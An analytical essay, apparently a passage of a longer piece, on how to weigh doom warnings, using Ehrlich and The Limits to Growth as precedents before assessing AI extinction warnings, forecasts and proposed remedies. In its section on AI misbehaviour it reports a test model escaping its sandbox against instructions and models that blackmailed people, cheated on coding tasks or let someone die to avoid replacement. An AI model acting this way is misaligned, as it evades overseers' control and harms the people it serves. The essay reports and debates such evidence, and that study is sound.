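A warning can be right about a danger but wrong about its size. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because a 1996 American government assessment found damage to spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. But it found no known damage to most forests, so a critic who remembered predictions of dying forests everywhere could count the warning as a failure. Stanley Baldwin's warning about bombing was also partly right. Bombers destroyed cities in the next war, but European civilisation survived. Palladium puts the war's toll at about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War.

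Self-defeating forecasts, like the warning about ozone, are even harder to classify because people have to judge what would have happened without the warning. The choice can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that, of 20 warnings, 5 came true and another 5 were about disasters that people averted. Laplace's rule gives 27 percent if the averted disasters count as failures, 35 percent if they are left out, and 50 percent if they count as true warnings.

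People who issued a failed warning can easily excuse it by claiming that it led others to prevent the disaster. Anyone who makes this claim should have to name the action that prevented the disaster, show that it came after the warning, and explain how it worked. Defenders of the ozone warning can do all three, but Ehrlich's defenders cannot, because the plant breeding and food aid that helped prevent the famines he predicted began before his book.

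The 1976 swine flu scare was one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, but even that case is arguable. One winter without an epidemic can't disprove a warning that gives only a probability. Twelve soldiers at an American army camp fell ill with a virus that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine for the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated and the epidemic never came, but the vaccination programme itself caused some deaths. Officials had reasoned poorly in relying partly on a supposed eleven-year cycle based on three epidemics. But the 1957 flu epidemic had killed about 70,000 Americans, so preparing for another could have been sensible even if it was unlikely. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

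### The survivor's problem

If Ehrlich's famines had happened, billions of people would have lived to record that he was right, but nobody could do that for a correct warning of human extinction. Every extinction warning that anyone can look back on has therefore failed, and this would be true even if such warnings were often well founded.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate how often catastrophes that would leave no observers occur. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, applies the idea to prophets and concludes that, for all anyone knows, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

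Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that two effects cancel out. Survivors do see a past with fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But the fact that anyone survived is itself evidence that the rate is low. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The chance of surviving the period is 1 − p(1 − q), and

P(no catastrophe, given survival) = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − q))

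If *p* is 20 percent and *q* is 50 percent, the chance of survival is 90 percent, and 89 percent of survivors look back on a period without a catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect, in which the survivors' figure is higher than the true 80 percent. But the full evidence is that there was no catastrophe and that people survived, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.89, or 80 percent. Someone who had never heard of the problem would use the same figure.

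A reader of the Cold Button Issues post made the same point with a coin. Suppose several people each have a blue tile and toss a biased coin many times. If the coin ever lands heads, the person's tile may be painted red. People whose tiles are still blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. They should still estimate the bias by counting heads, because a blue tile also suggests that the coin seldom lands heads. Cold Button Issues replied that a person can see a red tile but cannot observe being dead.

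The dispute is therefore about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence, which can make a large difference. Suppose there have been ten extinction warnings, all with the same chance of being right, and that 10 percent and 50 percent seem equally likely at first to be that chance. Humanity would have a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten in the first case and a 0.1 percent chance in the second. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the second case falls from one-half to about 0.3 percent; otherwise it stays at one-half.

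Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about the rules for such reasoning. The self-indication assumption favours theories that made a person's existence more likely, which supports Thomas. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from a population of observers, and the result can depend on which population they choose. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that accounts for both existence and selection. They argue that the choice of population makes no real difference if the population is large enough, but they leave the formal theory for later work.

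Thomas has the better argument, since it would be strange to ignore a fact because nobody could have observed the alternative. The shadow can also be checked against history. If disasters that kill everyone were common, disasters that kill half of humanity should be common too, and historians would have found them. But survival is weaker evidence against extinction warnings than the missing famines are against famine warnings, because a long safe history counts mainly against dangers that were present throughout it. It is much weaker evidence against a danger that depends on a new technology, and Thomas himself points out that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

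The survivor's problem doesn't apply to either book. Ehrlich's famines and the collapse in World3's standard run would both leave billions of survivors to observe them, so if they don't happen, the failure counts in full.

### When warnings would come anyway

The best version of the track-record argument doesn't depend on counting failures. It builds on Landau-Taylor's point that society would embrace some story of doom whether or not there was a danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, makes this exact:

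odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose a danger has a 1 percent chance of being real. If experts would warn of it 90 percent of the time when it was real and 10 percent of the time when it was not, a warning raises the chance to about 8 percent. If they would warn 80 percent of the time even when it was not real, a warning raises the chance to only 1.1 percent. In the second case, the public can learn almost nothing from the warning, even if many sincere and eminent people give it.

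Landau-Taylor thinks warnings of technological doom often arise this way, and nuclear winter is one of his examples. He says the theory came largely from scientists who openly wanted to frighten world leaders, and that later evidence went against it. The smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models implied. Some climate scientists still defend the theory, but a wish to persuade is a fair reason to check someone's work more carefully.

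His own history records that British intellectuals in the nineteenth century worried that industry would run out of coal, yet the public took almost no notice. An appetite for doom does not guarantee that a doom story will spread, so critics have to show that people would have embraced this particular warning without good evidence, which nobody has measured. A proper test would also need a list of harmless technologies that nobody warned about, and few people would think to write one.

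Critics who use this argument often miss that, even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't make the danger less likely. If a warning is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, the ratio in the formula is 1, so the warning is worthless as evidence and the odds of the danger stay the same. A critic needs some other reason to argue that the danger is unlikely.

The same test applies to reassurance. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists and politicians to cast doubt on evidence about their products. A company will usually call its product safe whether it is or not. The most useful evidence is the kind that would probably not exist if the speaker were wrong. The Antarctic ozone readings of 1985 were evidence of this kind, because a desire to prevent a catastrophe would not have made the instruments record a loss of a third.

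### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing how well experts predict political and economic events, collecting about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. For a typical question, experts gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening it. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock then compared the probabilities with what happened, checking, for example, whether events that experts called 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time.

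On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than a simple rule of predicting that recent trends would continue. Their accuracy depended on how they thought, not on their years of experience. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one grand theory hedgehogs, and those who combined many smaller ideas foxes. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) reports that the hedgehogs did worse, especially over long periods.

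Hedgehogs also learned less from surprises, changing their beliefs by only 19 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, while foxes changed theirs by 59 percent. Hedgehogs said they had nearly been right, that the event would still come, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the foxes still did better.

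Ehrlich fits this description closely. In *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, Epstein (2019) introduces Tetlock's research with the bet between Ehrlich and Simon, and traces Ehrlich's view of humanity to what he knew about animal populations. Ehrlich later argued that the timing was off and that the measures would have done good anyway, and both defences are on Tetlock's list of excuses. But Simon had one big idea too. Tetlock's findings are a good reason to discount a confident forecaster who never changes course, whether they predict disaster or plenty.

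Hedgehogs still deserve some attention. Some correctly predicted unlikely events, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also raised many false alarms, including one about a global depression. Their errors partly cancelled out, so the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average. A warning shared by experts with different theories therefore deserves more trust than the same warning from one of them, as long as they haven't copied each other.

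Specialists also don't always exaggerate the dangers they study. Tetlock and colleagues expected experts on nuclear proliferation to overestimate it, because that would make the experts' work seem more important. The experts did overestimate it, but by less than other forecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate even 25 years ahead. On border changes and secession, specialists were no better than other forecasters, and both groups guessed too low. The samples were small, and only 11 of the 34 people questioned in 1997 were proliferation experts.

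Better records of this kind may eventually help people judge warnings about extinction, but they do not yet settle much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks, including specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on ordinary questions). The specialists generally thought extinction more likely. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so their record gives no reason to prefer either view. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that extinction forecasts are hard to test because feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find.

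### How far evidence can move the estimate

The track-record argument can justify a low starting probability and a demand for better evidence than a graph or a famous name. Evidence about the particular danger then has to do the rest. Suppose someone finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if the danger is real:

| Past record | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
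| 0 of 48 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 5 of 20 | 27% | 88% |

People who choose different reference classes can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but even the most sceptical person in the table should revise their estimate a lot. Someone who refuses to look at the evidence because Ehrlich was wrong is making the hedgehogs' mistake. If a warning is supported only by its author's confidence, the estimate should stay near the starting figure.

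Past failed warnings don't identify an error in a new warning or prove that it contains one. They also can't show that a danger is too unlikely to prepare for, because that depends on the cost of preparing and the size of the possible loss. A critic who calls the danger impossible is also making a confident forecast, and needs a better reason than past failures. Epstein reports that 15 percent of the events that Tetlock's experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened.

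## How closely do AI risk warnings resemble these two cases?

AI risk warnings resemble *The Population Bomb* in the certainty of some speakers and the severity of some proposed remedies, but most are more careful than Ehrlich's forecasts. The biggest difference is that food per person soon rose, contrary to Ehrlich's forecasts, while AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. On the separate question of whether very capable AI would turn on people, the evidence is more like the evidence on *The Limits to Growth*, because it doesn't yet show whether the outcome will be good or bad.

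### Dates, conditions and probabilities

Ehrlich wrote that famine would come in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The closest match in the AI debate is a remark Yudkowsky made about children conceived in 2022. Pessimists Archive quotes two fragments of it, that they had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", and compares the remark to Ehrlich's claim that most victims of the coming cataclysm had already been born. Yudkowsky's remark implies a serious risk of death by 2027 or 2028, when those children will be old enough for kindergarten, but it doesn't predict that they will die. If they all start school safely, he will look too gloomy without having been strictly wrong.

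In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives a condition and a certain result, but no date. This is closer to the form of *The Limits to Growth*, which described what would happen if the world did not change course. The MIT team could rerun their model with different assumptions, but nobody can directly test Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim without building the AI they want to prevent.

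Most other warnings are stated as probabilities. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning on X. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent AI (making it pursue the goals its makers intend). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered current risks low. The headline omits "more than", which matters because a probability given only as a minimum is even harder to check than an exact one.

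Critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, so a percentage implies expertise that doesn't exist. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that the figure was "plucked out of thin air". They are right that nobody can calculate it from past cases, and journalists who present it as a measurement mislead their readers. But saying only that AI "could" kill everyone would be no more careful, since "could" applies to a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. Listeners can learn from the number how worried Hubinger is, but not whether his worry is justified.

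Mueller's joke about being "90 percent right" raises a different problem: no outcome that anyone could live to see would refute the estimate. Ten safe years would be only weak evidence against it. Someone who now finds a 10 percent risk and a 1 percent risk equally plausible would, after that decade, still give the higher figure a 48 percent chance of having been correct. Morgenthau, by contrast, flatly predicted nuclear war and lost credibility as the years passed.

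The usual reply is that many probabilities can be scored together. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A single 10 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, which is hard to tell from luck. But if someone gives 10 percent to each of 50 unrelated events, about five should happen. If none does, the forecaster is almost certainly too pessimistic, because honest 10 percent risks would all fail to occur only about once in 200 such sets.

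This works when there are many similar questions to score, which is not the case for extinction. Scoring the same people on other questions has not helped much so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of its 2022 tournament, found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Mueller's complaint therefore still applies to the extinction estimate, but not to the more ordinary forecasts that many of the same people make about AI.

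### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many forecasts of that ordinary kind. It is a detailed story of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, published with its writers' estimates of when AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually every mental task. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists those estimates for two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Each date is a median, meaning the writer thought the event was as likely as not to have happened by then.

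| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Several newspapers exaggerated how far the writers had retreated by comparing the new median with the 2027 in the title, which was only the most likely single year. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which suggests a postponed doomsday, although the article says the new forecast does not guess when AI might destroy humanity. Bailey had similarly treated the mineral table in *The Limits to Growth* as a list of deadlines.

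Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

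The Ehrlichs also moved their deadline and dropped a failing claim about India, but between editions of a paperback. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish each change with reasons, and they have moved their forecasts both earlier and later, as people should when they follow the evidence. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than 40 years between 2018 and 2022, which is a reason not to treat the current date as settled.

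### Have the forecasts of AI progress come true?

To overpower humanity, an AI would have to be far more capable than today's, so the first thing to check is whether AI is progressing toward that level. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast when AI would reach certain scores on standard tests. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
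|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by a wide margin. But they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50, so they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters in the tournament were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule is often hard to improve on over a few years, although extending trends misled Ehrlich and made von Foerster's equation fail.

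These results count against people who expected slow progress, but they don't show that people who warn about extinction forecast any better. The forecasts those people made themselves matter more. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, except for some dates and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

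AI progress in the first year of the *AI 2027* scenario was slower than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. They also listed misses: the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, the leading American companies' security was weaker than predicted, and a survey of how much the public cared about AI had barely moved. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original project, had expected slower progress. According to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the other forecasters moved towards its view during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back early the next year.

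Then progress sped up more than their model had predicted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent staff into Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given such a result less than a 4 percent chance.

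There are good reasons to be cautious about that estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* were in a similar position for about two years, until the technical report came out.

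AI has improved less at work that calls for judgement than at programming and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. On the original chart, that length doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. It is easier to train AI on programming and mathematics because the work is easy to check automatically, unlike the choice of a good research question.

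Even so, the main indicator for AI has moved in the opposite direction from Ehrlich's. Within a few years of *The Population Bomb*, a fair observer could see that harvests were exceeding his forecast. The equivalent for AI would have been a long stall in capability, which has not happened.

### Do AI models misbehave?

The warnings also depend on the claim that capable AI may not reliably do what people want. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident at OpenAI. Engineers were testing a model in what was meant to be a sealed environment, but against their instructions it found a way out and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. They could have shut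 the model down at any time if they had been watching.

Mitchell is right that this was a security failure, and it was far less serious than extinction. But the model did break out when it had the chance. Her explanation is only partly reassuring, because people who fear AI usually assume that some company will be careless.

The outside assessment of the danger from current models is less alarming. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

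Yudkowsky and Soares cite more dramatic behaviour from earlier tests, in which models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks or, in a scenario Anthropic invented, chose to let someone die to avoid replacement. They take these as signs that training gives AI strange goals of its own. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, reject this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that blackmail and cheating are human vices, which a model could easily learn from human writing, and that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people, they add, use AI every day in situations its makers never trained it for, and hardly anyone finds it plotting to kill people.

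Barnett and colleagues' more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no predictions anyone could test in advance. If a model behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares say the behavior reveals its strange goals, and if it behaves well, they say it learned to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without evidence.

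A reader of the essay replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so today's good behaviour can't rule them out. That is logically sound, but someone with an untestable theory would say the same. Another reader thought that AI wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous enough. This reply is better because it treats the critics' evidence of human-like vices as a reason for concern.

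It is hard to choose between these views now, just as it is hard to tell World3's runs apart before they diverge. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be mostly helpful until it is strong enough to resist control, while Barnett and colleagues expect it to be mostly helpful throughout, so helpful behaviour now is weak evidence for either view. Barnett and colleagues also predict a long period in which AI is strong enough to resist people sometimes but not to defeat them. AI's behaviour in that period would be much better evidence, provided the period is long enough for people to learn from it.

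### What could stop the trend?

Recht's accusation that *AI 2027* extends an exponential curve is fair, and the writers would accept much of it. Their favourite simple method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If AI doubles a programmer's speed, uplift is 2. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so the time until uplift rises from *u* to a target *U* is

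t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where *d* is the doubling time. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, at which point a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The logarithm of 19 to base 2 is about 4.2, so the answer is about 21 months, or May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. An Anthropic survey, in which employees put their uplift at 4, implies a faster doubling time of three and a half months. With those two figures, the date becomes May 2027. With a starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible figure, it becomes spring 2030. This range is narrower than the one from World3's resource estimates, but the formula has the same weakness as the one for chromium, because it assumes that growth continues at its recent rate.

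A shortage of food or metal raises prices, which encourages people to relieve the shortage. The AI race has no similar corrective, because more capable AI is more valuable, which gives companies more money and more reason to improve it further. AI that helps with research adds a second reinforcing loop. Ehrlich and the MIT team went wrong partly by underestimating what people could invent, but someone who underestimates invention in AI will expect dangerous systems to arrive later than they do.

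Growth could still run into limits. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the supply of computing power and human researchers to grow more slowly, and they list a shortage of good training data as another possible obstacle. The weakness in judgement that METR found could also slow research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. When Pessimists Archive raised diminishing returns as an objection, a reader rightly replied that they must set in somewhere, but the question is whether they do so before AI becomes dangerous.

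The best candidate for an AI counterpart to the new seeds is the ordinary work of making AI obey. Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers made cars and planes safe by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them, and that each generation of language models has become easier to control in the same way. Customers pay for reliable products, so companies have a financial reason to fix the faults customers notice. A theory of AI doom that leaves out this corrective repeats Ehrlich's mistake.

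The precedent is weaker against a fault that appears only once, after the AI has become too strong to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is that kind of problem and say engineers must get it right on the first try. Borlaug's wheat was already growing in Indian fields when Ehrlich published The Population Bomb. But Hubinger, whose job is to find an equivalent solution for superintelligent AI, says nobody at his company has one yet.

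The step from hostile AI to human extinction is also open to doubt. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will probably become superintelligent one day. But he says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how superintelligence, even with a motive, would kill everyone, and he thinks people who fear this know little about how wars work. Yudkowsky's comparison with chess is meant to answer this objection, since a child can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will use to win. The comparison gives good reason to expect defeat by a much cleverer opponent, but weaker reason to expect extinction, which is a far more extreme result. People are also confident about chess programs because they have watched them win countless games.

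### Who gives the warnings?

Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, but he made forecasts about agriculture. The MIT team were experts in simulation, but most economists thought their model got the economy wrong. Many people who warn about AI also build it, so they know more about their subject than Ehrlich knew about agriculture. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

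Marcus and Ball both stress that knowing how to build AI does not mean knowing what it would do to the world, and Ball criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for saying that only a "moron" would ignore the experts. Machine learning specialists have no special knowledge of war, biology or how governments respond to a crisis, all of which affect whether an AI could kill everyone. They do know whether they can control the systems they are making, so Hubinger's admission that they lack a plan deserves weight on that narrower question.

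Ehrlich gained fame from his forecasts, and AI companies may gain from theirs, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Marcus argues that whenever people warn about extinction, investors "toss in billions more". If he is right, the warnings speed up what they are meant to stop. But investors had a more obvious motive, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger sincerely believe what they say. Hubinger has also said that his own employer is not clearly on track, which would be an odd thing to say to promote its products. The sceptics have interests too. The founders of Mechanize, for example, would have to close their business if they accepted the warning.

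Experts disagree about AI much more than confident people on either side imply. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median specialist in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer. Both figures are far below Hubinger's estimate, which covers only ten years. They predate ChatGPT, and the superforecasters who gave the lowest figure had also underestimated AI progress the most. Even so, the specialists' figure doesn't show a consensus that extinction is likely. In 1968, by contrast, fear of famine was common among officials and scientists, and it proved wrong, so agreement among AI experts would not have settled the matter anyway.

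### What would the remedies cost?

Proposed measures against AI risk vary widely in severity. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. In his 2023 Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wanted countries to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

These proposals differ on whether they meet the earlier condition that a policy's harm should be less than *p* × *s* × *L*. Suppose the chance of extinction is only 1 percent and a measure would remove a tenth of it. With 8.3 billion people alive, the measure would save 8.3 million lives on average. A pause might well do less harm than that. But a 1 percent risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would kill 10 million on average, more than the measure would save. Yudkowsky can defend his demand only because he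 thinks extinction is far more likely, so his remedy, like Ehrlich's, depends on his certainty.

With a loss this large, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any measure, so it matters a lot whether a given measure would work. If one company paused while its rivals carried on, that would remove hardly any of the risk. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training the most advanced systems, which would be a problem for any agreement that left China out.

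Governments can end a pause if the danger turns out to be false, but nobody could undo the forced sterilisations of 1976. Pessimists Archive raises a serious objection to a pause, which is that people would die for want of drugs discovered with AI. How strong that objection is depends on how many such drugs there would be. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI could end all disease in about a decade, a claim that Ball says leaves drug developers speechless. Any estimate of the lives lost to a pause therefore also relies on a forecast, and forecasts of AI's benefits are no better tested than forecasts of its harms.

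Ball and Marcus worry more that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, an effect that begins before any government acts. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, sexual images of children and faked political videos. Extinction warnings could crowd out these laws, although some measures, such as outside testing and liability for damage, would help with both present harm and the risk of extinction.
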